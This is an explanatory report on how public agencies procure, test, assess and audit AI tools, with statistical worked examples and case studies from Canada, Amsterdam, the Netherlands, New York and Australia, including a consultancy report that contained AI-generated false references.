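A warranty makes a vendor accountable for its figure. The vendor can promise that it ran the test as described, which is very easy for an honest company to do. It can also promise that the product will reach the same figure on the agency's own cases, a much bigger commitment because the result depends partly on whether the agency's web pages are correct. A vendor may therefore promise only a figure low enough that the product is sure to reach it. The usefulness of either promise depends on how well the contract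 enforces it.

Agencies could also share what they learn. The coalition's registry holds vendors' descriptions of their own products, but other buyers' results would be more useful. One city in Johnson and colleagues' study had to invent its own measures to evaluate a gunshot detector because the vendor supplied neither evaluation results nor advice on how to do an evaluation. Without a shared record, the next city to buy the detector has to repeat that work.

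In May 2025, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 3119, a formal standard for the whole purchasing process (IEEE, 2025). According to its abstract, it sets out steps for defining the problem, preparing the tender, evaluating vendors and their products, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. The standard is 177 pages long and has a list price of $172 from one reseller. An agency with no process of its own could save a lot of time by adopting it. But the standard only covers how to buy, so a city that follows it still has to decide how many wrong answers it can accept. It may also be too much for a small town with one IT employee.

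Small vendors can fairly complain that nearly all of these remedies burden them more than they burden large suppliers. Eight of the nine vendor employees whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed worked at firms of 50 people or fewer. A firm of five may have to stop work on its product to answer questionnaires that a large supplier can assign to a department. If every city asks for something different, the extra work will favour the large suppliers that already dominate the market.

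Agencies can reduce that burden by asking less about low-risk tools and by sharing the work of testing. If two officials each spend three minutes marking every one of the 600 answers in the imaginary county test, the work takes 60 hours. Twenty counties that apply the same state rules could split it and spend three hours each, and a small vendor would then need to take only one test to sell to all of them.

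## Testing a system before it is bought or used

A test helps a buyer only if it measures whether the product does the agency's own tasks well enough for the people the agency serves, compared with what they would otherwise get. A chatbot that explains tax deadlines well may be bad at working out who belongs to a household, and one that serves most claimants well may fail those who ask in another language. A chatbot that is right 85 per cent of the time would be a big improvement on phone staff who are right 50 per cent of the time, but worse than staff who are right 95 per cent of the time.

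### Public benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets anyone compare models. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, worked out what a benchmark would need before a government could rely on it:

- Its tasks depend on one another, like the steps in handling a claim.
- They are realistic, and occur in realistic proportions.
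- They come from public-sector work.
- The results include what the system costs to run.
- The results show whether some groups of people fare worse than others.

None of the 1,304 papers analysed met all of these criteria. Only 1.9 per cent reported any measure of fairness, and 20.7 per cent reported cost. Eight benchmarks tested connected tasks specific to the public sector, in areas such as courts, logistics and security, but none covered benefits or tax.

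The researchers labelled 54 papers by hand, then used a language model for most of the sorting. The model accepted tasks as realistic, or as forming a process, more readily than the researchers did, so it probably didn't reject many papers on those grounds. It was stricter about what counted as public-sector work, so it may have missed a few relevant benchmarks. The search also covered only benchmarks for agents, so it could have left out plain question sets like the Californian food assistance questions from the Los Angeles experiment.

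A good benchmark score is a reason to shortlist a product, but the agency still has to find out how the product handles the agency's own cases.

### Canada's tax helplines

Agencies rarely know how accurate their existing service is. Between February and May 2025, Canadian auditors made 167 calls to the national tax agency's helplines, asked general questions and checked the answers. They also marked 153 recordings of real calls. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) gives these accuracy rates for the human agents:

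| | General questions, auditors' own calls | General questions, recorded calls | Questions about the caller's account, recorded calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the agency's chatbot, and to publicly available AI tools. Charlie answered two correctly and the public tools answered five. Charlie did worse partly because it held only general information on personal income tax, as the auditor general, Karen Hogan, told MPs in a hearing published on openparliament.ca. Four of the six questions were about benefits or business taxes.

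According to CJME, Hogan also said that Charlie, at 33 per cent, was "a little more accurate" than an agent on personal taxes, but six questions are far too few to support that comparison.

### What a small sample can show

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range of true accuracy rates reasonably compatible with a test result. For two right answers out of six, the range is about 4 to 78 per cent. If Charlie's true accuracy were 4 per cent, it would get two or more right only about one time in forty, and if it were 78 per cent, it would get two or fewer right about as rarely. For five right answers out of six, the range is 36 to 99.6 per cent.

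The two ranges overlap widely. If someone shuffled the seven right and five wrong answers at random between Charlie and the public tools, a gap this large would appear about a quarter of the time. The test was a good reason to investigate Charlie further, but it did not establish how accurate Charlie was.

Ministers also objected to the sample size behind the finding about human agents, with less justification. Wayne Long, the secretary of state responsible for the tax agency, said the agency checks 100,000 of its own calls a year and finds about 90 per cent accurate. "I think I'd take the 100,000 sample over 167 any day," he said (House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, *Evidence*, 2025). The finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, added that the 17 per cent figure came from about 50 calls, while the agency receives 32 million a year (House of Commons Standing Committee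 on Public Accounts, *Evidence*, 2026).

The population size of 32 million hardly affects the precision of a random sample, which depends mainly on the sample's own size. If the auditors got right answers on 17 per cent of about 50 calls, the confidence interval is roughly 8 to 30 per cent, which is imprecise but enough to rule out an accuracy rate of 90 per cent.

The two figures differ mainly because they measure different things. About 80 per cent of the calls the agency marks concern a caller's own account, which agents handle well. The agency also marks generously. In a sample of evaluations that the auditors reviewed, the agency had rated every business tax call accurate and complete, while the auditors judged 90 per cent of them accurate and only 50 per cent complete. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct for the wrong mix of calls or lenient marking.

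The auditors' 17 per cent has a different weakness, because the auditors chose the questions. On real recorded calls, agents answered 50 per cent of general individual-tax questions correctly. The published percentages suggest that this figure rests on only eight calls. If so, the interval runs from 16 to 84 per cent. The service clearly did badly on the auditors' questions, but its accuracy on the public's questions remains uncertain.

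### From Charlie to a generative chatbot

In November 2025 the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) upgraded Charlie, its tax information chatbot, to a generative version. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) reports that the new version was "approximately 90%" accurate in tests before its release. The older version at one stage used an accuracy threshold of 70 per cent. It cost more than C$18 million to develop and run and answered over 18 million questions, at about a dollar each.

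A beta of the generative version answered over 1.5 million questions from the public from April to August 2025, before the November upgrade, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's briefing notes, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). The upgrade was meant to expand its sources from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000.

The agency told Parliament that it could not determine precisely how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. A random sample would be enough. If accuracy is near 90 per cent, a sample of 600 transcripts would measure it to within about two and a half percentage points. At three minutes each, one person could mark them in 30 hours.

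Testing is worth doing because so many people use these systems. The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot answered more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026, according to the agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026), which gives no accuracy figure. If the pre-release score still held, about 65,700 of those answers were wrong, or about 980 a day during tax season. Many of the mistakes would be harmless, and the chatbot may have improved since, but the published figures don't show whether it has.

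A system can answer every test question correctly and still make many errors in use. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance that it answers *n* independent questions without a mistake is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 correct answers, the true error rate could still be 1 per cent, or about 6,570 wrong answers in a tax season like that one. The rule holds only if the questions are independent. Ten questions, each reworded thirty times, give the agency much less evidence than 300 different ones.

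### A government test on real questions

Canada's central web team has published much more about its own tool, AI Answers, which searches government web pages and writes a short reply with a link. Visitors to government pages tried it in three trials, and staff with expertise in each subject scored a sample of the answers. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) reports these results:

| Trial | Web pages offering the tool | Questions | Accuracy | Positive feedback |
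|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 2 | 1,763 | 94% | 88% |
| October–November 2025 | 12 | 2,866 | 95% | 77% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 112 | 3,222 | 96.7% | 65% |

The questions covered immigration, unemployment benefits, pensions and tax, so they are much closer to what agencies need than a general benchmark is. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that newer models have since overtaken. Feedback got worse as accuracy rose, perhaps because the later questions were harder. This is a good reason not to use satisfaction as a substitute for accuracy.

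The headline accuracy figure is the share of answers without an error. In the second trial it was 95 per cent, but only 80.5 per cent of answers were fully correct and useful. The departments also graded answers drawn from their own pages, and in the third trial an AI system graded 174 of the 1,155 sampled answers. The published results don't distinguish a poor link from a mistake that could make someone lose a benefit.

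In the second trial, the team scored 94 answers in 22 languages other than English and French. The scores were similar to those for the official languages, and the team concluded that the tool works for questions in other languages. The result is encouraging for the 22 languages as a group, but about four answers per language is far too few to show that the tool works in any particular one.

### How an average hides a group

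Overall accuracy depends on the mix of questions, so it can hide very poor results for a small group. Suppose 5 per cent of questions come in another language, and the tool answers 57 per cent of those correctly and 97 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.05 × 57 + 0.95 × 97 = 95 per cent. The agency could truthfully publish that figure even though more than four in ten answers to the smaller group were wrong.

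A larger random sample adds few questions from the smaller group, because 95 per cent of the added questions come from everyone else. It takes much less testing to add questions from the smaller group directly, report their results separately, and weight them by their true share when calculating the average.

### A test for a benefits assistant

For example, an agency choosing between two software products to answer claimants' questions about housing benefit can run the following test before it signs a contract.

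1. **Real questions.** Staff pick 400 questions at random from last year's calls, emails and visits. They remove personal details but keep the original wording, including the spelling mistakes.
2. **Hard cases.** They add 100 questions from each of three groups: self-employed people with irregular income, separated parents who share the care of a child, and people who ask in another language. Neither vendor sees any questions in advance, and the agency keeps a second set for retests.
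3. **Expert answers.** Two specialists separately write the correct answers before either product has run. They work from the statute, since a manual may contain an unlawful shortcut such as income averaging. If they can't agree on an answer, the test treats referring the person to an official as the correct response.
4. **Severity weights.** An unnecessary refusal to answer scores 1, a minor mistake 2, and a mistake that could cost someone money or the right to appeal 20.
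5. **Repeat runs.** Each product answers every question five times, in a fresh session each time. An error that appears in one run out of five has an 80 per cent chance of escaping a single run and a 33 per cent chance of escaping all five.
6. **A human baseline.** The phone staff answer the same questions with their usual reference material and time limits. Markers see all the answers in the same format, without knowing who or what wrote them.
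7. **Thresholds.** Before anyone sees a result, the agency writes down what counts as a pass. Here, a product must have a lower harm score than the staff on the random questions, and the top of the 95 per cent interval for its serious mistakes must be below 3 per cent. It must also make no more serious mistakes than the staff in any of the three groups.

The first run on the 400 random questions might produce these results:

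| | Phone staff | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 332 (83%) | 372 (93%) | 360 (90%) |
| Unnecessary refusal (1) | 20 | 4 | 28 |
| Minor mistake (2) | 30 | 8 | 9 |
| Serious mistake (20) | 18 | 16 | 3 |
| Harm score | 440 | 340 | 106 |

A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose product A, but its harm score is more than three times product B's. Product A also fails the test, because 16 serious mistakes in 400 answers are compatible with a true rate above 6 per cent. For product B, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 2.2 per cent.

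The weights are value judgments, and claimants' representatives should help set them. Here the exact weights hardly matter, because B scores better than A whenever a serious mistake counts more than a minor one.

Product B also does better than the staff on questions involving self-employed people and separated parents. But on the 100 questions in other languages, it makes 14 serious mistakes and the staff make four, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The problem barely showed in the random sample, which had only about 20 such questions. The agency could ask the vendor to fix the fault and then retest the product with the second set of questions, or it could buy product B and send questions in other languages to staff with interpreters until a later version passes.

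If two markers each spend three minutes on every one of the 2,100 first-run answers, the marking takes 210 hours in total, or about six weeks of one person's time. In the repeat runs, they can check only the answers that have changed. This is a small expense compared with the C$18 million spent on Charlie, but a village council buying a meeting transcriber doesn't need such an elaborate test.

The results also help the agency decide when to suspend the tool after launch. It might mark 100 random answers every week and suspend the tool if three or more contain serious mistakes. If product B's true rate of serious mistakes matches its test result, the tool would be suspended by chance about twice a year. If it began making serious mistakes as often as the phone staff, each weekly check would have about a four in five chance of catching the problem.

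### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, a statistical model that scored welfare applications, after testing it unusually thoroughly. Staff would investigate applications with high scores. Investigators could demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing the model in 2019. It wanted to carry out fewer investigations and to find real problems in a larger share of them. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

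The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. Its design made it fairly easy to see how each fact affected the score. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city's data protection officer, an external privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

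In 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the error rates, shown here per 1,000 applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

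The second row suggests a bias against foreigners, who were about 30 per cent more likely to be investigated without cause. The third row suggests that the same model was biased against Dutch people, because its flags were more often wrong for them. If one group makes mistakes on its applications more often than another, closing one of these gaps tends to widen the other. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

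The city had also measured its caseworkers, which few agencies do. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data so that past mistakes by people with non-Western nationalities counted for less and those by people with Western nationalities counted for more. The gap almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth checking. In the Dutch government's public algorithm register, the City of Amsterdam said the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

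The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better at picking out applications with problems. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than foreigners. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023.

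The excess flags probably arose because investigators had found a problem in more than half of the training cases, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of ordinary applicants. A cut-off that suits the first group will flag too many people in the second. The city could have raised the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain than the excess flags.

Chance may account for some of the difference between women and men in how often a model wrongly flags them. If a pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the women and 12.3 per cent of the men, the gap would be 2.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. A city that wants to detect a gap of that size needs a larger or longer pilot.

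The project's manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Stopping was still the right decision because, even if the bias was partly due to chance, the model had failed the city's own test of usefulness. The city estimated that the project had cost about €535,000. The city then returned to a manual process that its own analysis had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among caseworkers.

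Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, helped persuade the designers of Smart Check to remove age and several other variables. In March 2022 it nevertheless called for an end to the project, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. No test could have settled this objection, because it rests on a judgment about how a city should treat people who ask for help. Elected councillors should make that judgment before testing starts. Amsterdam's councillors heard about Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to begin.

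### What tests miss and pilots can find

A test on past questions can't show how people will behave when they use the tool. In the AI Answers trials, some people never replied to the tool's clarifying questions, apparently because they hadn't scrolled down to see them. The tool also made slightly more errors on follow-up questions than on opening ones. A laboratory test that puts one complete question at a time to the tool would not have revealed either problem. The trials also exposed outdated official instructions for submitting forms.

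An agency can look for these problems in stages, exposing more people only after the tool has passed the previous stage.

| Stage | What happens | Who can be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past cases | Specialists mark the answers | Nobody |
| Shadow run | The tool handles today's cases, but nobody acts on its output | Nobody |
| Small pilot | A limited group uses the tool, and staff mark a random sample | People in the pilot |
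| Wider release | More people use it, and the weekly checks continue | Anyone who relies on a wrong answer |

A shadow run is especially useful when a rule has just changed, because last year's questions won't cover the new rule. It also shows whether current cases resemble those in the test. If Amsterdam had run the corrected model this way for three months, it could have discovered the excess flags without investigating anyone because of them.

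During the small pilot, the agency should keep using its old process for a randomly chosen half of the cases. Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during its pilot, which prevented a direct comparison of the two. The Pulitzer Center's account, however, describes a human review of the same applications.

### When rejecting a tool does harm

Delaying or rejecting a safer system also causes harm. In the housing benefit example, the phone staff make serious mistakes in 4.5 per cent of answers and product B in 0.75 per cent. If claimants ask 100,000 questions a year, keeping the staff instead of using product B leads to 3,750 more serious mistakes a year, including about 430 during the six weeks of marking. Those six weeks are justified because they help avoid buying product A by mistake, but a two-year approval process would be hard to defend.

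The comparison should also include people who get no answer. Canada's tax agency received more than 32 million calls in 2024–25, and just over 10 million reached a human agent. Someone who can't get through may guess or ask a free public chatbot, so an agency should test a free chatbot alongside the products it might buy. If the free one does just as well, the agency can't justify paying for a product on the grounds that it gives better answers, though it may still want its own chatbot for privacy or control over the chatbot's sources.

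Agencies have reasons to hold software to a somewhat higher standard than staff. People may trust an answer on an official website more than one from a hurried agent, and one faulty page can mislead thousands of people before anyone notices. But the agency can correct that page once for everyone, while retraining thousands of agents takes months.

The existing service may also be easy to improve. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the completeness and accuracy of answers counted for 9 per cent of a helpline agent's performance score, while call length and keeping to schedule counted for 45 per cent. Changing those weights would probably cost far less than a chatbot, so a fair test would compare the chatbot with staff already working under the new weights.

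## Impact assessments and independent audits

Impact assessments and independent audits cover an agency's plan for using a system as well as the system itself. They are meant to catch failures such as ignoring careful test results or launching a system before anyone has read the relevant statute. In an impact assessment, the agency writes down, before it uses a system, whom the system could harm and how the agency will prevent that harm. In an independent audit, someone who did not build or sell the system and does not run it examines it against stated criteria.

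Officials also speak of systems as "assured", "certified" or "registered", and these words cover very different amounts of scrutiny.

| Check | Who does it | When | Against what | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The agency | Before launch | A set list of questions about harm | Only if a rule or a manager makes the launch depend on it |
| Conformity assessment | The vendor, or sometimes a certifying body | Before sale | Legal requirements for the product | A product that fails may not go on sale |
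| Assurance review | Usually a consultancy that the agency hires | At any time, often after something has gone wrong | Whatever the agency and the consultancy agree | None; the agency decides |
| Performance audit | A public auditor | Usually after launch | The auditor's own criteria | None, apart from publicity |
| Public register | The agency, which publishes a description | Around launch | Required fields on a form | None |

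Under the EU's AI Act, the vendor of a benefits system normally carries out the conformity assessment on its own product, so the check that looks strongest is usually a self-assessment. Public auditors are more independent but tend to review systems late. New York City's comptroller and Canada's auditor general both examined chatbots that the public had already been using for years.

### How Canada scores a system

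Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into production. The work has four steps:

1. Staff answer questions about the system, the decision, the data and the people affected. Each answer carries points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, is the raw score.
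2. They answer further questions about safeguards, such as consultation and bias testing. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of these points, it can take 15 per cent off the raw score.
3. The result determines the impact level. Level 1 runs up to 25 per cent, level 2 to 50, level 3 to 75 and level 4 to 100.
4. The level determines the department's duties. At levels 3 and 4, a human must make the final decision.

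From level 2 upwards, the department also needs a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. It must publish at least a summary of the findings before launch, a rule introduced by the government's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

A system with a raw score of 54 per cent is in level 3, but enough safeguards lower it to level 2, where the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards is sensible, but the department scores its own safeguards, so a project team that wants full automation has an incentive to describe them generously. Publication and peer review help because they let an outsider compare the answers with the system.

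### Europe's delayed assessment

The AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before they first use it. The agency must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system could harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what the agency will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It then notifies the national regulator of the results, but it doesn't have to wait for approval.

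No agency has to do this yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that decide who gets benefits, to 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements began. Standards make it easier for vendors to meet their duties, but an agency hardly needs them to write down whom its own system might hurt, and it could start now.

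The amendment also makes it easier to use personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could make the eventual assessments more informative, since an agency must know which claimants are immigrants to find out whether a tool treats them worse.

### American, Australian and British rules

The White House's 2025 instructions on high-impact AI gave US agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. The assessment must cover the system's purpose, data, likely effects and cost, and someone in the agency who did not work on the project must review it. Agencies must stop using a system that lacks these safeguards.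 On paper, this is the strongest check in these five sets of rules, but each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact and can grant itself waivers.

The second version of Australia's policy on government AI, which took effect in December 2025, requires each federal agency to publish a statement about its use of AI, keep an internal register of uses, name an owner for each use and assess the riskier uses. The requirements start on different dates, several of them in 2026.

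British departments must publish an algorithmic transparency record, which describes what a tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and its risks. Government policy requires this, but no statute does, and nobody approves the record. Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the government's website in January 2025, almost a year after the government made them mandatory.

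### Tools that do not "decide"

Many rules date from when the main worry was software that made decisions, so their wording determines whether they cover a chatbot or a drafting tool.

| Rules | Chatbot that gives the public general information | Tool that summarises files or drafts decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Probably escapes, because it makes no decision about a particular person | Covered if it supports such a decision |
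| EU | Usually escapes the high-risk rules, but must make clear that it is AI | May escape if it does only preparatory work and does not profile people |
| United States | Usually escapes, because no official bases a decision on it | Covered only if its output is a principal basis for the decision |
| Australia | Covered if the public deals with it directly | Covered if it materially influences a decision |
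| United Kingdom | Covered, but the duty is only to publish | Covered if it significantly influences a decision |

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, which suits generative AI. The American wording is easier to dispute, because an agency can always say that the official's own judgment was the principal basis for a decision, even if she signs nearly every draft unchanged.

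Most of these rules would not have covered New York's chatbot, even while it was telling employers that they could take workers' tips. Legislators could cover such chatbots by basing the assessment requirement on how much a wrong answer could harm someone who relies on it. This would require an assessment for a chatbot that explains appeal deadlines but not for one that gives library opening hours.

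### What Dutch auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit has examined government algorithms more persistently than most public auditors. In 2022 it checked nine of them against a list of basic requirements, and only three met every requirement (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

Purchasing caused some of the failures. Two organisations had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of them, the office for identity data, could not check for itself whether its algorithm correctly judged the quality of passport photographs, which created a risk of discrimination. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

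The three algorithms that passed the audit included one that partly automates decisions about whether someone is medically fit to drive, so an agency can meet the requirements even for high-stakes decisions. The auditors also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

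For *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. It found that the organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of these systems. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, they didn't know whether the system met expectations, sometimes because nobody had set a goal beforehand. Only 5 per cent of the systems appeared in the public algorithm register.

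The organisations rated 30 of the systems (about 7 per cent) as high-risk. That may be roughly right, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes. But the organisations rated their own systems, and a low rating spares them the AI Act's stricter requirements. The auditors called for outside oversight of these ratings.

The register had since grown to 675 entries by 1 January 2025, according to a Dutch government letter to parliament. Ministries promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of 2025. The two figures are hard to compare because the register also contains algorithms that are not AI.

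In May 2026 the auditors published a detailed check of iTrechter, a police algorithm that searches roadside camera data for suspicious driving patterns. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* covers 48 risks, most of which the police controlled well or partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each search profile, which can run for no more than a year. But the police had never done the legally required data protection assessment. They also did not track what happened after the algorithm flagged a car for the highway team, so they couldn't know how many of the drivers they stopped had done nothing wrong.

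Members of parliament then asked how the police checked iTrechter for bias. The auditors replied in writing in June 2026 that the police gave objective reasons for the characteristics in each profile, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination. But the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, where a neutral characteristic happens to single out one group. For about half of the profiles, the police had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data.

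### New York and Canberra

New York State's comptroller audited New York City's management of AI in 2023. When the comptroller followed up in 2026, the city had only partly carried out each of the audit's three recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. It had published preliminary guidance on generative AI and started to develop a process for assessing risks, but it still lacked requirements for approving AI tools and procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

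New York City agencies could choose whether to take part in the risk assessments, and they reported their own AI tools to the city's technology office, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). As a result, the city had no complete list of the AI it used. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will assess tools and take complaints from the public, was due by June 2026. By late summer, the city had budgeted for six positions and announced nothing further.

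The state government has a similar problem. Its comptroller predicted in 2025 that the state's first inventory of AI would miss some uses, partly because staff had received no training in recognising them. New York Focus later found gaps in the inventory.

Australia's Department of Social Services, which withheld its legal advice on Robodebt from the Ombudsman, now publishes a statement about its AI. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* summarises how that statement has changed. The page is on an independent site that uses a language model to write such summaries. In February 2026 the department listed most of the policy's requirements as "in development". By July it had an approved strategy and a chief AI officer, and it had promised to assess every proposed use for risk, legal, privacy and security issues. It said that staff check all output and that the public does not deal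 with its AI directly.

In September the department disclosed a tool that turns handwritten applications to the National Redress Scheme into machine-readable text. The scheme is for survivors of institutional child sexual abuse. Staff compare the text with the original before they act on it. The disclosure is useful because applicants now know that software has processed their forms and that the original counts if the two differ.

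The tracker finds all eight required elements in the department's statement. That score measures whether the statement is complete. A promise to carry out legal assessments would be much more convincing if the department published an assessment.

### Australia's automated penalties for jobseekers

Australians on unemployment benefits generally have to look for work and attend appointments. Since 2018, under the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system has penalised people who do not. They get a demerit for missing an obligation without a valid reason. After five demerits in six months and two checks on whether the requirements suit them, they enter the "penalty zone". There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. The third ends their payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again. In the last quarter of 2024, the system suspended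 payments to about 195,000 people.

Several sections of the law require an official to make an active decision before a penalty applies. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) found no evidence that the software had ever included a step for that decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in August 2025 that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Parliament had changed the law so that officials could choose whether to cancel payments, but the process kept cancelling them automatically.

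The department responsible, Employment and Workplace Relations, had separately identified three faults that affected at least 1,326 people. The first wrongly imposed demerits, suspensions and cancellations on 1,165 people and went undetected for five years. While fixing it, technical staff introduced a second, which wrongly penalised 73 people. The third moved 88 people towards penalties before anyone had finished assessing whether they could comply.

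Deloitte found that two of the three were design errors rather than software bugs. The designers had mistranslated the policy into rules in 2018, and the code followed those rules. As with Robodebt, testing the software against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

The department struggled even to stop the system. In September 2024 it paused cancellations of one type because the software was not following the law, but errors in the department's internal processes then led to 45 more. Its public statistics for that quarter list 45 cancellations, affecting fewer than one participant in a thousand. Readers would probably have taken the low figure as a sign of restraint, although all 45 cancellations were mistakes.

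Deloitte concluded that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions, and it could not trace the software's rules back to the legislation. The government resumed some cancellations in October 2026.

### The invented references

The department commissioned Deloitte's review in December 2024 for about A$440,000. The firm delivered its short statement of findings in June 2025 and a 237-page report in July.

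Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the Deloitte report credited a colleague with a book outside her field. He concluded that the book was either a hallucination or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*), and he alerted the press.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* show that on 22 August a deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, sent Deloitte a journalist's questions and asked for an answer the same day. Deloitte's report cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford that did not exist, one of them on five pages, and an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and cited it to support a point about software design. According to the journalist, Carney argued in that article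 against excessive conditions on welfare.

Deloitte apologised and described the errors as poorly transcribed references. On 2 September it told a different department, Finance, that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. Rishniw replied on 8 September that nobody had told her department this. Her department had agreed to certain AI tools, but only for analysing computer code. Deloitte acknowledged that its staff had also broken the firm's policy on telling clients about AI.

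Rishniw asked Deloitte to correct its account to Finance, explain how it had verified the references, and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the price. The firm agreed to refund the instalment. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, wanted it to refund the full price.

A corrected report followed on 26 September. Besides correcting the references, Deloitte had to rewrite its summary of Deanna Amato's case, the lawsuit over Robodebt's income averaging, because the original included an invented quotation from the judgment. This was worse than a bad footnote because the report was reviewing whether a welfare system followed the law, and it misreported a leading case on that subject. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), its Australian chief executive accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

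### Checking the checker

Deloitte maintained that the corrections changed none of its findings. This is probably true of the main findings, which rest on the software's code, interviews and the department's own records. Whether 1,165 people received wrongful penalties does not depend on whether a welfare lawyer's book exists. The department had itself identified the three faults and confirmed the 45 cancellations.

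But the firm reached this conclusion through an internal review under its chief risk officer. An outside reader who finds several invented sources can't easily tell which other passages went unchecked. The errors also gave anyone who disliked the findings an easy reason to dismiss them, and jobseekers had the most to lose if that happened.

The department could have caught the false references by checking them before it accepted the report. If the report had 200 references and each took three minutes to find, a junior official would have needed ten hours to check them all. An agency could start with a random sample of 20. If a tenth of the references were false, the sample would have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one, which would be reason enough to send the report back.

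Neither Deloitte nor the department had caught the errors in the report. They came to light because it was published and a specialist happened to read it, recognised a colleague's name and knew her field. If the department had kept the review confidential, as agencies often do with consultants' work, the invented judgment might have stayed in its files and been repeated in later advice.

The review's limits got less attention than its footnotes. Deloitte described the work as advisory, did not follow Australian auditing standards and gave no legal advice. It could therefore report that the software conflicted with the statute's requirements, but not whether any individual cancellation was unlawful. The title "Statement of Assurance" could easily lead readers to expect more. The department should have paired the technical reviewers with a lawyer to answer the legal question.

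### When the vendor pays the assessor

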